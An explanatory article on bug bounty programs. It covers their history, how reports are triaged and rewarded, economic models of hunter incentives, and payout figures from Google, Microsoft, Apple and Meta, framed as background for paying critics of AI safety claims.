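# Bug bounty programs: what the economic evidence shows, and what it implies for paying critics of AI safety claims

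## How a bug bounty works and what can be measured about it

A bug bounty program is a standing offer by an organization, the vendor, to pay outsiders, called hunters, who report security flaws in its systems. A hunter may be a person, a team or an automated system. A security flaw is a mistake that an attacker could use. For example, a web page might run a stranger's code in the visitor's browser, or a server might give one customer another customer's files. Google has run a program since November 2010 and, according to its *VRP 2025 Year in Review*, paid more than $17 million to over 700 hunters in 2025.

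The vendor pays hunters only for results, whereas a consulting firm bills for its time whether or not it finds anything. A hunter who searches for a month and finds nothing earns nothing, and the vendor may never learn that the search took place.

Bug bounties appeal to people who want outsiders to challenge safety claims. A safety claim is a developer's statement, backed by argument and evidence, that an AI system is acceptably safe in some respect. The developer benefits if the claim holds up, and a critic who could find the error has little financial reason to look for it. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) lists Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI among the companies that have started new bounty programs as interest in bounties for AI safety has grown.

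Most histories begin with Netscape, the maker of an early web browser. Its press release of October 10, 1995, preserved on a mailing list as *Bugs Bounty??* (1995), offered rewards to users who found bugs in the test version of Navigator 2.0. Associated Press' *Bag A Bad Bug For Bucks* reported a prize of $1,000 in cash for a severe security flaw and Netscape merchandise for lesser bugs. Another news item, *netscape rewards bug finders* (1995), said that only the first person to report a bug would collect, a condition that most later programs have kept. Google started a bounty program in 2010. Four founders started HackerOne in 2012. HackerOne and Bugcrowd are platforms, meaning companies that run bounty programs for many vendors. The US Department of Defense used HackerOne for "Hack the Pentagon", the federal government's first bounty. It ran from April 18 to May 12, 2016, and more than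 250 hunters sent in at least one report (Adams, 2016, *Ashton Carter*).

### One report, from submission to fix

A bug hunter who finds, for example, that a Google web page will run code planted by someone else reports the flaw through a form. Google asks for an accurate description, steps to reproduce the flaw and a believable attack scenario. It prefers a short demonstration to a video about the consequences.

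Google receives around 200 reports a week, according to its *Frequently asked questions*, and each starts with the status "New". The report then goes through triage, in which Google's engineers decide whether it is valid and new, and rate its severity. They make a first pass within a few days, but one of them may then need up to two weeks to reproduce the flaw and work out what an attacker could do with it.

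If the engineer decides that the problem is real, the status becomes "Accepted" and the engineer files a bug with the team that owns the product. If a hunter has already reported the same issue, the status is "Duplicate". The remaining reports are marked "Won't fix", which can mean that the product is working as intended, that the impact is so small that Google accepts the risk, or that Google's own staff had already found the flaw. In the last case the hunter had found a real flaw, but a count by status would treat the report as an error. Acceptance is provisional, since the panel that sets rewards can still decide that the issue is a duplicate or falls outside the program.

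Reports and flaws are different units. Wang and colleagues, who all have Google affiliations, explain that most reports yield no "product bugs", but one report can yield several because reviewers pass each problem in it to the team concerned. When several product bugs share one underlying problem, the study counts that problem once. By this count, Google's main program and its cloud offshoot received 957 distinct flaws from 487 hunters in 2023 and 2024. Another study may use "bugs" to mean reports, or product bugs before this merging, in which case its totals are not comparable.

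Severity is a rating of how much harm a flaw could do, usually low, medium, high or critical. On bug bounty platforms, either the vendor sets it or the hunter calculates it with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, a formula that gives a flaw a score of up to 10 based on features such as how easily an attacker could exploit it. According to Walshe and Simpson's *An Empirical Study of Bug Bounty Programs*, scores of 9.0 and above are typically rated critical, and scores of 3.9 and below are rated low. At Google, a panel of senior security staff meets weekly to set rewards. According to Google's *Our Rewards Philosophy*, the panel starts from the most dangerous attack its members can think of, even if the hunter missed it.

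The panel then sets the reward using a table, based on the kind of flaw and how sensitive the affected product is. A flaw that lets someone run their own code on a server behind Google's most sensitive services pays up to $101,010 before any bonus, up from $31,337 before July 2024. The same kind of flaw on a minor site that Google gained through an acquisition pays between $1,337 and $5,000. The panel multiplies the sum by 1.5 if the hunter explains the root cause and proposes a fix, and halves it for a poor report. Google's worked examples range from $300, for a flaw that an attacker could exploit only after a million requests, to $151,515, for an exceptional report of a server takeover.

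A quorum of the panel has to agree, normally within two or three weeks of acceptance, and the hunter may learn the amount before the flaw is fixed. According to Chromium's *Life of a Security Issue*, a finance team rather than the security team then arranges payment in the Chrome browser's program. The status changes to "Fixed" once a security engineer has verified the repair. Shopify's *A Look Inside Our Bug Bounty Process* describes a similar sequence, with a triager, a check with the people responsible for the affected system, and a panel that meets at least weekly.

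### Who gets paid, and by whom

When two hunters report the same flaw, Google's rule is "First in, best dressed". Its 2010 launch notice told hunters that only the first report of an issue Google had not already identified was eligible. A duplicate, meaning a correct report of a flaw that someone else reported first, usually earns nothing, though Google sometimes pays for one that improves or speeds up the fix. Duplicates are still evidence of rediscovery, the independent finding of the same flaw by a second party, who could as easily have been an attacker.

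Programs differ on when two reports count as duplicates. Google typically pays once per root cause, so a hunter who finds twenty pages exposed by one missing protection gets one reward. *What do finding statuses mean on bug bounties?*, a help page from the platform Cantina, defines duplicates more narrowly, as reports that share both a root cause and a realistic attack path to the same impact. A vendor that switched definitions would change its duplicate count even if hunters behaved the same way.

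A program's scope is the set of systems and kinds of flaw the vendor will pay for. Google covers its own services that handle reasonably sensitive user data. It excludes partners' sites, companies it bought less than six months ago, and attacks such as phishing its employees. A report is invalid if it describes something that is outside the scope or is not a security flaw, so the vendor's choice of scope partly determines how many invalid reports it gets. Staff still have to read these reports, and the load can become heavy enough to stop a program. This happened to Google's open-source program in 2026, according to *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026).

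Anyone can take part in a public program, while a private program is limited to hunters whom the vendor or platform invites. Hunters on HackerOne need reputation, a score that rises with valid reports, to get these invitations, which gives some of them a reason to report flaws for no money. Google also held four invitation-only events in 2025, where it received more than 380 reports and awarded nearly $3 million.

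Some organizations run a vulnerability disclosure program, which accepts reports of flaws but doesn't pay for them. These programs appeal to hunters mainly because they offer legal protection. After the Pentagon pilot, the Secretary of Defense ordered a policy of this kind. The U.S. Digital Service's *Identifying Security Vulnerabilities in Department of Defense Websites* describes it as a clear statement that people who report flaws in the department's systems are acting legally.

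Platforms give vendors access to a crowd of hunters and, for a fee, triage the reports. When Walshe and Simpson studied HackerOne, it let vendors list a program for free, charged them an extra 5% on each reward, and charged separately for running the program. Hunters can also sell to exploit brokers, who buy undisclosed flaws to use or resell them rather than to have them fixed. Wang and colleagues note that brokers tend to offer orders of magnitude more than bounty programs do, but for a much narrower selection of flaws. Google typically refuses to reward flaws that it receives through a broker.

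### The quantities

According to the Department of Defense, HackerOne helped recruit 1,410 participants for the Pentagon pilot, who sent 1,189 reports, of which 138 were valid and unique. The pilot cost $150,000, about half of which went to hunters. The first report arrived 13 minutes after the start. Walshe and Simpson write that hunters found the 138 flaws within six hours, but the department gives 138 as the final total for the pilot.

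The valid rate is the share of submitted reports that the vendor confirms as real security flaws. Here it is 138 out of 1,189, or 11.6%, with duplicates counted as failures. One could also count duplicates as valid, since the hunter was right. Suppose, for illustration, that 400 of the other 1,051 reports were correct but someone else had already reported the same flaw. The duplicate share, which is duplicates divided by all reports, would then be 34%. Counting those duplicates as valid would raise the valid rate to 45%, about four times the original figure.

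Cost per valid finding is total spending divided by the number of distinct valid flaws, which here is $150,000 divided by 138, or about $1,090. Rewards account for roughly $540 of that, and the program's other expenses account for the rest. A vendor that does its own triage has to include its engineers' hours to get a comparable number. The U.S. Digital Service compares the $150,000 with a departmental estimate that a comparable audit by an outside firm would have cost more than $1 million. That estimate doesn't give a cost per finding, because the audit might have turned up more or fewer than 138 flaws.

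The elasticity of supply measures how strongly findings respond to money. It is the percentage change in flaws reported divided by the percentage change in reward:

elasticity = (% change in flaws reported) ÷ (% change in reward)

If rewards double and the number of flaws found rises by 20%, the elasticity is 0.2. An elasticity above 1 means that findings grow proportionally more than the reward. Wang and colleagues measure the reward as the average paid per flaw, not the maximum in the posted table. The average is closer to what hunters earn, but it also rises when they report more severe flaws at unchanged prices, so part of the measured change in reward may be a result of what hunters did rather than a cause of it.

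The last quantity is the share of all valid reports, or of all reward money, held by the few most productive hunters. It matters which of the two a study uses, because reporting one server takeover to Google can earn as much as reporting a hundred minor flaws.

### Who holds the data

Vendors have the fullest records, including rejected reports, but Walshe and Simpson complain of poor transparency in many programs. Wang and colleagues could count distinct flaws only because they had Google's internal data. They excluded all flaws that came from grants and in-person events, to isolate the effect of the ordinary reward table, and they had no information on the same hunters' activity in other companies' programs. Their data also cover only one vendor, and a very large one.

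Platforms have data on many vendors, but they earn money by persuading vendors to run programs, so the totals they choose to publish are partly advertising. Researchers can instead collect whatever a platform's website shows, as Walshe and Simpson did between December 2018 and January 2019. They gathered 5,832 reports from HackerOne's public feed, about one in twelve of the almost 72,000 flaws hunters had submitted there by then. Only some entries showed the severity or the reward. Bugcrowd listed 99 programs but no individual reports, and Synack, another platform, made no data public. The study also had details on the top 100 hunters at HackerOne and 92 leading hunters at Bugcrowd. Data of this kind mostly miss private programs, which is a problem because platforms invite their best hunters into them.

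Public disclosure pages contain the text of individual reports and are useful for seeing which flaws people find, but the reports are heavily selected. On its main site, Google publishes a report only if the flaw is fixed, the hunter asks for publication and Google agrees, so a valid rate calculated from that page would be 100%. Chrome's program is less selective because Google automatically makes the record of a fixed flaw public after 14 weeks.

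Almost no one records how much effort hunters spend looking for flaws. About 1,150 of the 1,410 people who joined the Pentagon pilot sent no report, and they may have tested the department's websites for three weeks or never visited them. Effort is also unknown in programs that run for years, so when reports dwindle, it is impossible to tell from the count alone whether flaws are getting scarce or hunters have left for a newer program where flaws are easier to find.

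## Economic models of paying strangers to find flaws

Schechter (2002), in *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, argued that a vendor whose bounty program has stopped receiving reports can conclude that its software has become hard to break, provided that the reward is still on offer. Later models also include the cost of writing and checking reports, the vendor's work in reading them, and attackers who are looking for the same flaws.

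### An unclaimed reward as a measure of security

Schechter's measure is the "cost to break", the lowest expected cost at which anyone could find and exploit a flaw. Suppose a vendor offers $10,000 for every new flaw and repairs each one until the reports stop. Anyone who expected to find another flaw for less than $10,000 could profit by reporting it, so when no more reports come, Schechter infers that the cost to break is at least $10,000. Buying a flaw sets an upper bound. If a company pays $2,000 for a working attack on a rival's product, that product's cost to break is at most $2,000, because a criminal could have bought the attack for the same price. Schechter hoped that vendors would advertise such comparisons, because customers had no good way to tell secure software from insecure software.

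The lower bound holds only if skilled hunters know about the offer, are looking, and trust the vendor to pay. Competition also weakens the bound, because a hunter who expects a one-in-four chance of being first will spend at most $2,500 pursuing a $10,000 bounty. Hunters who can't see how many others are searching might therefore all ignore a flaw that would cost $3,000 to find. A high cost to break may still be too low to protect a valuable target, since an attacker who stands to gain $50,000 will spend more than $10,000.

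A vendor that offers a fixed reward of $10,000 pays that amount even for a flaw that took an hour to find. Schechter developed the alternative in *How to Buy Better Testing* (2002), where the vendor starts with a low reward and raises it until someone claims it. Ozment (2004), in *Bug Auctions*, works through an example in which the reward starts at $100 and rises by $1 an hour. (Ozment writes "$1/day", but the sums use hours.) After two weeks without a report, the reward stands at $436. The vendor then releases the product with a new starting reward of $250, and after 32 days without a report it can advertise that a reward of $1,018 remains unclaimed.

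Ozment points out that a rising bug bounty is an auction in which a single buyer, the vendor, raises the price until one of many sellers accepts. This reverses a Dutch auction, in which a seller lowers the price until a buyer accepts. A hunter who has found a flaw can wait for more money, but someone else may report it first.

In auction theory, attracting one more bidder can be worth more than any fine-tuning of prices and fees. Bug hunters face a high barrier to entry because they have to learn the product and search it unpaid. Ozment therefore recommends large rewards at the start, public credit for hunters, and a promise to keep the auction open for a minimum time or until a minimum sum has been paid out. The vendor can forecast the bill as the hourly increase times the number of hours, plus the starting reward times the number of flaws. With an hourly increase of $1 for a year, 20 flaws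 and a $100 starting reward, the bill would be $10,760.

Trust is a harder problem. A vendor could falsely claim that a report was a duplicate and keep the money. Ozment proposes a third party that checks the reports, ranks their severity and pays from funds the vendor has deposited in advance. Hunters can also cheat, by selling a flaw to criminals after reporting it but before the vendor has fixed it, or by conspiring with an engineer who plants flaws. Ozment suggests withholding part of the reward if attacks using the flaw appear before the fix, but concedes that this doesn't fully solve the problem.

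Bounties and auctions are only two ways to trade in flaws. Rainer Böhme, then at the Technical University of Dresden, compared several. The notice for his talk, CCC's *Vulnerability markets* (2005), lists sharing circles, bug auctions, derivatives and cyber-insurance. In a sharing circle, a broker collects flaws and passes them on to the circle's members. A derivative is a contract that pays out if a particular security event happens, so its price can reflect traders' estimate of the risk even when nobody reports a flaw. Insurance premiums also put a price on risk.

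Markets for software flaws can do harm. In *Market for Software Vulnerabilities?*, Kannan and Telang (2005) found that an unregulated market, where brokers buy flaws and warn only their own clients, almost always does worse for society than a public body that warns everyone. HackerOne's *The Wolves of Vuln Street* describes a system-dynamics model of the wider market, in which buyers who want flaws for attacks can outspend defenders.

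### The decision to submit

The early proposals have little to say about bad reports. Consider a hunter who has already found something that might be a flaw. The vendor pays B if it accepts the report, which happens with probability p. Writing the report costs c whatever the outcome, and a rejection costs the hunter a penalty f, such as a lost deposit or a lower reputation score. The expected reward is pB and the expected cost is c + (1 − p)f, so the hunter should submit when

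pB > c + (1 − p)f

or, solving for p, when

p > (c + f) ÷ (B + f)

The time already spent searching doesn't enter the calculation, because the hunter can't get it back.

Suppose a successful report earns $1,000 and a failed one carries no penalty. If a report takes an hour to write and the hunter values that hour at $50, the threshold for sending it is a 5% chance of success, or one in 20. If a language model writes the report for $0.50, the threshold falls to 0.05%, or one in 2,000. A hunter would then profit on average from sending all of a scanner's output, even knowing that 99.9% of it is wrong.

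The vendor's costs rise as the threshold falls. If triage costs $25 a report, the vendor spends $500 on triage for each valid flaw at the 5% threshold and $50,000 at the 0.05% threshold. Those figures apply to the worst reports still worth sending, and the average report will be better. A higher reward also lowers the threshold. If a report costs the hunter $50, raising the reward from $1,000 to $10,000 takes the threshold from 5% to 0.5%, so a vendor that pays more to attract good hunters should expect more bad reports too.

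A penalty for rejected reports can offset the effect of cheap writing. When a report costs $0.50 to write, a penalty of about $52 per rejection brings the threshold back to 5%. A fee of $49.50 on every report would do the same, but good hunters would lose much more money. A hunter who is right nine times out of ten would lose $49.50 per report to the fee, compared with an average of about $5 to the penalty. Schechter proposed a fee to cover the cost of processing.

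Platforms have recently moved towards penalties. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) reports that Cantina takes a deposit with each submission, keeps it if the report is spam, and refunds it if the hunter made an honest mistake. Bugcrowd permanently bans hunters who send masses of low-effort reports. A ban heavily penalizes a hunter with a valuable reputation, but it barely affects someone who can open another account.

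The probability p also accounts for the risk of a duplicate. Suppose a hunter is 90% sure that a flaw is real but sees only a 5% chance of being the first to report it. Then p is 4.5%, too low to justify an hour of writing but high enough to justify spending 50 cents. When reports are cheap to produce, programs should therefore receive more correct duplicates as well as more invalid reports.

### Why hunters leave the checking to the vendor

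When reports are cheap to write, hunters also have less incentive to check a finding before sending it. Suppose a hunter can pay k to learn for certain whether a finding is real. Checking saves the cost of writing up a false finding, c, and any penalty for sending it, f, so it pays when k is less than (1 − p)(c + f), where p is the probability that the finding is real. If 20% of findings are real and there is no penalty, a hunter who spends $50 on each report should be willing to pay up to $40 for a check. If each report costs $0.50, the limit is $0.40. A $25 penalty for each invalid report, equal to the vendor's triage cost, would raise that limit to $20.40.

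Laszka, Zhao and Grossklags, in *Banishing Misaligned Incentives for Validating Reports in Bug-Bounty Platforms* (2016), built a fuller model of this problem. A hunter spends time t searching and time v checking. The search turns up D(t) possible flaws, of which a fraction Φ are real. The hunter throws out those that checking has shown to be false and sends the rest. With an average reward b and an hour worth W, the hunter's payoff is

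b × Φ × D(t) − W × (t + v)

In this model, hunters gain nothing by discarding a false finding and lose nothing by submitting it. Because checking only uses up their time, they never do it, however quick it becomes. The vendor then has to read all the false findings.

In the main numerical example, 20% of findings are valid, a valid report is worth 10 to the vendor, and processing any report costs 1. The vendor does best with a reward of 2.07. At that reward, 100 findings include 20 valid reports, which bring the vendor about 139 after rewards and processing, and 80 invalid reports, which cost it 80 to process.

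Laszka and colleagues compare three remedies. An accuracy threshold admits only hunters whose share of valid reports stays above a set level. A rate limit caps how many reports a hunter can send in a given period. Their own proposal, a "validation reward", is a deduction for each invalid report in their model, so it is equivalent to the penalty f.

| Remedy | Gain to the vendor if all hunters check well | Gain if some check poorly |
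|---|---|---|
| Accuracy threshold | 70% | 31% |
| Rate limit | 55% | 13% |
| Deduction for invalid reports | 69% | 52% |

The deduction is the best remedy when hunters differ in how fast they check, because it lets each one decide how much to check. A hunter keeps checking until another hour would save less in deductions than the hour is worth, so fast checkers check more and slow ones check less. An accuracy threshold holds everyone to the same standard, and slow checkers either waste time meeting it or leave. The rate limit is also easy to set wrongly, which can leave the vendor worse off than having no rule. If the reward is too low, the remedies don't help and may drive hunters away.

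The percentages come from illustrative parameters, so their ranking is more informative than their sizes. The model also leaves out duplicate reports, so each valid report has the same average value to the vendor, and no hunter loses a reward because someone else reported the flaw first.

### Racing against attackers

Speed is central to the model in Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang (2024), in *Merchants of vulnerabilities*. The vendor first chooses a release date and its rewards, and then three groups start searching. Experts look for severe flaws, non-experts look only for minor ones, and malicious hunters look for severe flaws to exploit. Only the first to find a flaw gains anything from it. An expert who wins receives the reward B and a gain in reputation worth r, and chooses this level of effort:

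effort = K × (B + r) ÷ [(n + m) × s]

Here K is the probability that a severe flaw remains at release, n is the number of experts, m is the number of malicious hunters, and s measures how costly it is to search.

Because reputation is part of the prize, effort rises less than proportionally with the reward. If reputation is worth as much as the money, doubling the reward raises effort by 50%, an elasticity of 0.5. Oyama and colleagues offer a similar explanation for the low elasticity that other researchers measured on HackerOne. The vendor's best reward for a severe flaw rises with the damage an attack would do and with the attackers' profit, and falls by 50 cents for each extra dollar of reputation. For a minor flaw, the best reward is half the expected cost of leaving users to discover it.

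Gal-Or and colleagues find that a bounty raises the vendor's profit whenever it is feasible. In their model, a bounty is feasible if the vendor's best reward is above zero and both experts and malicious hunters have some chance of finding a severe flaw first. These conditions hold when the malicious hunters' profit, adjusted for the cost of searching, exceeds the experts' gain in reputation by an amount within a certain range. If malicious hunters gain too much, outcompeting them costs the vendor more than it is worth.

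This result is weaker than it sounds, because a vendor that is free to offer nothing will choose a positive reward only if paying helps. Profitability is therefore almost built into the definition of feasibility. The profit formula also leaves out the cost of triage. Finally, the experts' and attackers' chances of finding a severe flaw first add up to one, so the model assumes that someone always finds it and that the reward affects only who does. If many flaws would otherwise have stayed hidden, the model overstates the damage that a bounty prevents.

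Duplicate reports affect only the hunters in this model, because the vendor spends nothing on reading them. Hunters anticipate the risk that someone else will report a flaw first, so doubling the number of people looking for severe flaws halves the effort each of them makes. Under the model's assumptions, a vendor running a private program should invite fewer experts than the number of attackers it expects.

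Oyama and colleagues add a triage cost and let experts decide whether to join. Experts keep joining until the expected payoff just covers the cost of taking part, including the effort of complying with anti-spam rules. In the main example, stricter rules cut the number of experts from about 26 to 9. If triage is free, the vendor's total costs rise from 13.1 to 14.3 because attackers win more of the races. If triage is expensive enough, the savings on reading reports outweigh the extra damage. A vendor that can freely adjust its reward never gains from the stricter rules in this example, because it could have reduced the number of experts by paying less.

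Each remaining expert's chance of being the first to find a severe flaw also rises, from 1.7% to 2.3%. A platform that tracks success per hunter could therefore think that a harmful rule was working. However, the model leaves out the rules' main benefit, which is stopping low-quality reports, because it contains no such reports. It also assumes that hunters and attackers look for the same flaws, but Oyama and colleagues cite evidence that the two groups often find different ones.

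### When a reward turns attackers into hunters

Gal-Or and colleagues' model fixes in advance who is malicious. *Crowdsourcing from Hackers*, published in *Management Science*, instead lets people choose between reporting a flaw and misusing it. The vendor also searches for the flaw, and each party's chance of finding it first depends on its share of the total effort. Unlike in the previous model, it may be that no one finds the flaw.

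Suppose the vendor offers a $5,000 bounty. Someone who could make only $100 by misusing the flaw might not have searched without the bounty, but now does. The paper's term for such people is "cooperative". Someone who could make $3,000 would have attacked without the bounty but now prefers the reward, and is called "coopetitive". Someone who could make $20,000 attacks anyway, and is called "competitive".

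The bounty can help the vendor by getting outsiders to do some of the searching and by diverting people from attacking. The outside searching is worth most when the vendor is bad at finding its own flaws. As for diversion, if the $3,000 attack would have cost the vendor $100,000, a $5,000 reward leaves both sides better off. A bounty is worthwhile if the vendor is inefficient enough at finding flaws compared with outsiders, or if enough of the outsiders are coopetitive. The second condition can hold even for a vendor with excellent security staff, so AI tools that help vendors find their own flaws would not make bounties pointless.

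A larger crowd can make the vendor worse off, because the vendor has to offer everyone the same reward. A $5,000 offer that persuades a few potential attackers to report flaws instead also attracts many people who were never a threat, and the vendor has to pay them when they win. As their number grows, the best reward to offer may rise, fall, or drop to zero. These extra searchers still make the system safer, so an organization that cares more about security than cost should welcome them. A bounty lowers the overall risk of misuse, even though the vendor may cut back its own searching and the remaining attackers may respond by working harder.

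An extension of the model covers duplicate and invalid reports, without distinguishing between them. Hunters submit more of these bad reports as they put in more effort, and reading them leaves the vendor's staff less time to search for flaws themselves. Penalizing bad reports makes hunters check more and search less, so it hurts a vendor that relies heavily on outsiders to find flaws and either gets few bad reports or can process them quickly. Better tools for sorting reports avoid this problem, as long as they don't cost too much.

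This seems to contradict Laszka and colleagues, but their example has four invalid reports for every valid one, a ratio at which a penalty should help. The bigger weakness is treating duplicates and invalid reports alike. A hunter can often test whether a flaw is real but usually can't tell whether somebody else has already reported it, so penalizing duplicates would punish bad luck and discourage hunters from reporting real flaws. The paper also rules out deliberate spam, so it offers little guidance on people who send thousands of machine-written reports hoping that one succeeds.

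### Predictions

| Question | Prediction | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Price response | Higher rewards bring more effort, but less than in proportion if hunters also value reputation. | Gal-Or and colleagues |
| Entry | Experts join until the expected payoff only just covers the cost of taking part. | Oyama and colleagues |
| Entry | A larger crowd improves security but can cost the vendor more than it gains. | *Crowdsourcing from Hackers* |
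| Invalid reports | They increase when writing gets cheaper or rewards rise, unless rejection is costly. | Submission threshold |
| Invalid reports | Hunters don't check their findings unless a rule gives them a reason to. | Laszka and colleagues |
| Duplicates | The risk of coming second reduces each hunter's effort as the crowd grows. | Gal-Or and colleagues |
| Duplicates | Penalties can backfire if the vendor depends on outsiders and has few bad reports. | *Crowdsourcing from Hackers* |

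## What programs pay and what a finding costs

People use four different numbers for the price of a flaw: the advertised maximum, the mean payment, the median payment and the full cost per valid finding. Suppose a vendor advertises rewards of up to $250,000 and in one year pays for 100 flaws: 80 at $500, 19 at $5,000 and one at $100,000. Nobody earns the maximum, the mean payment is $2,350, and the median is $500. If the vendor also spends $165,000 on platform fees and on staff to read the reports, its full cost per valid finding is $4,000.

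Company announcements mostly give the maximum payout and the yearly total. A typical successful hunter earns something closer to the median, and a vendor drawing up a budget needs to know the full cost.

### What the largest vendors report

Google's record total for 2025 was $17.1 million, shared among 747 hunters, according to TechRadar's *Google will now pay up to $1.5 million* (2026), which puts its spending since 2010 at more than $81 million. Microsoft paid more than $20 million to 562 hunters in its latest program year, as ITPro's *Microsoft forks out record-breaking sums with expanded bug bounty program* reports. Abdullahi (2026), in *Microsoft Bug Bounty Payouts Reach $20 Million*, adds that 2,531 reports were eligible. Apple has paid over $35 million to more than 800 hunters since it opened its program to the public in 2020. Meta (2025) announced in late November that it had paid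 over $4 million that year, and SecurityWeek's *Meta Paid Out $4 Million via Bug Bounty Program in 2025* (2025) gives the number of rewarded reports as 800. Dividing the totals gives these approximate means:

| Vendor | Period | Total | Mean per hunter | Mean per eligible or rewarded report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 2025 | $17.1 million | $22,900 | — |
| Microsoft | July 2025 to June 2026 | over $20 million | $35,600 | $7,900 |
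| Apple | 2020 to 2025 | over $35 million | $43,750 | — |
| Meta | 2025, to late November | over $4 million | — | $5,000 |

The mean payment per hunter is easy to confuse with the mean per report. Tom's Hardware's *Apple doubles security bounty to $2 million* (2025) calls $43,750 Apple's "average award", but that is the average total each hunter collected over about five years, possibly for several reports. At Microsoft the mean per hunter is four and a half times the mean per report.

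The mean payout per hunter can also fall without a vendor cutting any reward. Microsoft paid $17 million to 344 hunters in one year, or about $49,400 each (Microsoft, 2025). The next year the total was higher, but 63% more hunters shared it, so the mean fell by 28%. Some of the increase went to flaws that earned smaller rewards. After Microsoft widened its scope to cover eligible open-source and third-party software, among other things, it paid more than $800,000 for over 300 additional reports, or roughly $2,700 each.

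A rising mean is just as hard to interpret. Meta paid more than $14 million for over 7,800 reports in the decade to 2021, or about $1,800 each (Meta, 2021), compared with $5,000 each in 2025. Meta may have paid more for the same kind of flaw, or hunters may have reported more serious flaws. The mean also depends on the target. At its invitation-only events in 2025, Google paid about $4,900 per report filed in Las Vegas and $12,300 per report at a Sunnyvale event devoted to cloud services.

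The advertised maximum is even further from what hunters usually get. Microsoft offers up to $250,000 for flaws in software that runs on customers' own machines and $100,000 for cloud flaws, and its largest reward in the latest year was $200,000. Apple doubled its top reward to $2 million in 2025, and bonuses can raise the total above $5 million. Earning the top reward requires an exploit chain, an attack that uses several flaws in sequence, as powerful as the spyware that companies sell to governments. Apple also offers $1 million for broad unauthorized access to its iCloud storage service and $100,000 for a complete bypass of Gatekeeper, the Mac's check on downloaded programs. Nobody had demonstrated either attack when Apple announced those rewards, according to the passage quoted in *Evolution of Apple Security Bounty Program*. An offer like that costs nothing until someone claims it,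 and on Schechter's argument it is also weak evidence of security.

### The typical payment

Bug hunters sent Meta roughly 13,000 reports in 2025, and Meta paid for 800 of them, about 6%, so the median payment per report was zero.

Medians for rewarded reports are harder to find, but the HackerOne data that Walshe and Simpson collected in 2018 and 2019 give some idea of the spread. For the 3,000 most recent disclosed reports, they found:

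| Severity | Share of reports | Mean payment |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 8.5% | $7,924 |
| High | 19.6% | $2,610 |
| Medium | 33.5% | $786 |
| Low | 28.8% | $225 |
| None | 9.6% | $0 |

The weighted mean payment was about $1,510 per report. The median report by severity described a medium flaw, and medium flaws earned $786 on average. Critical flaws made up less than a tenth of the reports but earned about 45% of the money. Rewards for critical flaws ranged from $200 to $200,000, so even that rating is only a rough guide to the payment.

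The same study contains several other averages, all much lower. The average bounty across all programs was $318. The top 25 companies on HackerOne had paid $11.9 million for over 19,000 flaws, or about $630 each. An average program spent about $84,000 a year on 156 valid reports, or $538 each. These averages and the ones in the severity table can't all describe the same population. If critical flaws were as common as in the table, 156 reports would include 13 of them, which at $7,924 each would cost $103,000, more than the average program spent in a year on all its reports. Most likely, reports with a published severity and reward come disproportionately from generous vendors or involve unusually serious flaws. A new vendor that budgeted from the severity table would probably set aside too much.

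### Google's 2026 repricing

In spring 2026 Google raised its highest rewards and cut many ordinary ones. The top Android reward rose from $1 million to $1.5 million. It is for an attack on the Titan M security chip in Pixel phones that needs no action from the user and persists on the device. Google pays $750,000 for the same attack without persistence, up from $500,000.

In Chrome, by contrast, Google cut the base reward for a memory-safety flaw to $500, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties*. Such flaws are mistakes in how a program handles memory, and some let an attacker run code. A hunter could earn a multiple of the base reward by showing that an attacker could reach and exploit the flaw, but some rewards were still a tenth of their former size. Google kept its offer of up to $250,000 for a full exploit chain against the browser.

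Google said AI had changed what it needed from hunters. *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs* (Paganini, 2026) quotes the company's announcement that AI tools had made it much easier to explain a flaw's root cause, suggest a fix and find variants of known problems. Google said its own software could now do much of this for Chrome, so it no longer wanted to pay for long write-ups and asked for short reports with concrete proof that the bug existed. After a surge of AI-driven submissions, it also phased out bonuses it had introduced in 2025. On Android, it put more weight on kinds of flaw that AI tools find hard to detect. Unlike Chrome's rules, Android's new rules strongly encourage hunters to include a patch.

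Google expected its total rewards for 2026 to rise, so by its account the change was not a way to save money. The total could rise if many more flaws qualify at the lower prices, and it would then be a record in a year when the reward for a typical Chrome flaw fell sharply.

Chrome's release notes show how far individual payments could fall. SecurityWeek reported that in 2025 Google paid $43,000 for a critical "use-after-free" flaw, in which a program keeps using memory it has already released. Google's September *Stable Channel Update for Desktop* (2026) lists $2,500 for another critical use-after-free flaw and $500 for a high-severity flaw in Chrome's PDF software. These flaws are not equivalent, because the reward also depends on how much of an attack the hunter demonstrates, but that alone probably doesn't explain the seventeenfold difference between the two critical flaws.

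On October 13 Google partly reversed the cuts. It quadrupled the base reward to $2,000, offered up to $20,000 for flaws that let an attacker control what gets written to memory in Chrome's more sensitive processes, and added a $2,000 reward for medium-severity flaws unrelated to memory (Gangwar, 2026, *Google will pay you up to $20,000 for Chrome security bugs*). The new rates cover reports filed after April 30 that were still awaiting evaluation, so two hunters who reported similar flaws on the same day in May could earn very different sums, depending on how quickly Google evaluated their reports. The reversal suggests that Google had cut rewards for the harder memory flaws too much, although most of the new rates are still far below what it paid for the best reports in 2025.

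### Bounties compared with salaries

The classic estimate of cost per flaw comes from the early years of two browser programs. Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner (2013), in *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs*, examined about three years of rewards for Chrome and Firefox:

| | Chrome | Firefox |
|---|---|---|
| Total rewards | about $580,000 | about $570,000 |
| Number of rewards | 501 | 190 |
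| Mean reward | about $1,160 | $3,000 |
| Share of patched flaws found through rewards | 28% | 24% |

Chrome paid varying amounts, usually small but with a chance of a large prize, while Firefox paid a fixed sum. The two programs spent similar amounts, but Chrome's found more than two and a half times as many flaws. Far more of Firefox's flaws were critical, however, so the comparison doesn't show that Firefox overpaid. Finifter and colleagues attribute the difference in severity to the browsers' designs. Chrome splits its work among processes with limited privileges, so a single mistake gives an attacker less access.

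Finifter and colleagues then compared the programs with hiring an engineer for a browser security team. According to their figures, as quoted in Network Computing, rewards averaged $485 a day for Chrome and $658 for Firefox, while an engineer with a salary of $100,000 and overheads of 50% cost about $500 a day. (The three-year totals imply about $530 and $520 a day, so the daily figures probably cover slightly different periods.) Each program therefore cost about as much as one employee. An engineer who cost $150,000 a year would have had to find about 130 flaws a year in Chrome, or 50 in Firefox, to match the programs' price per flaw. They concluded that rewards were between 2 and 100 times more cost-effective than hiring, a range that is presumably so wide because nobody knows how many flaws another engineer would have found.

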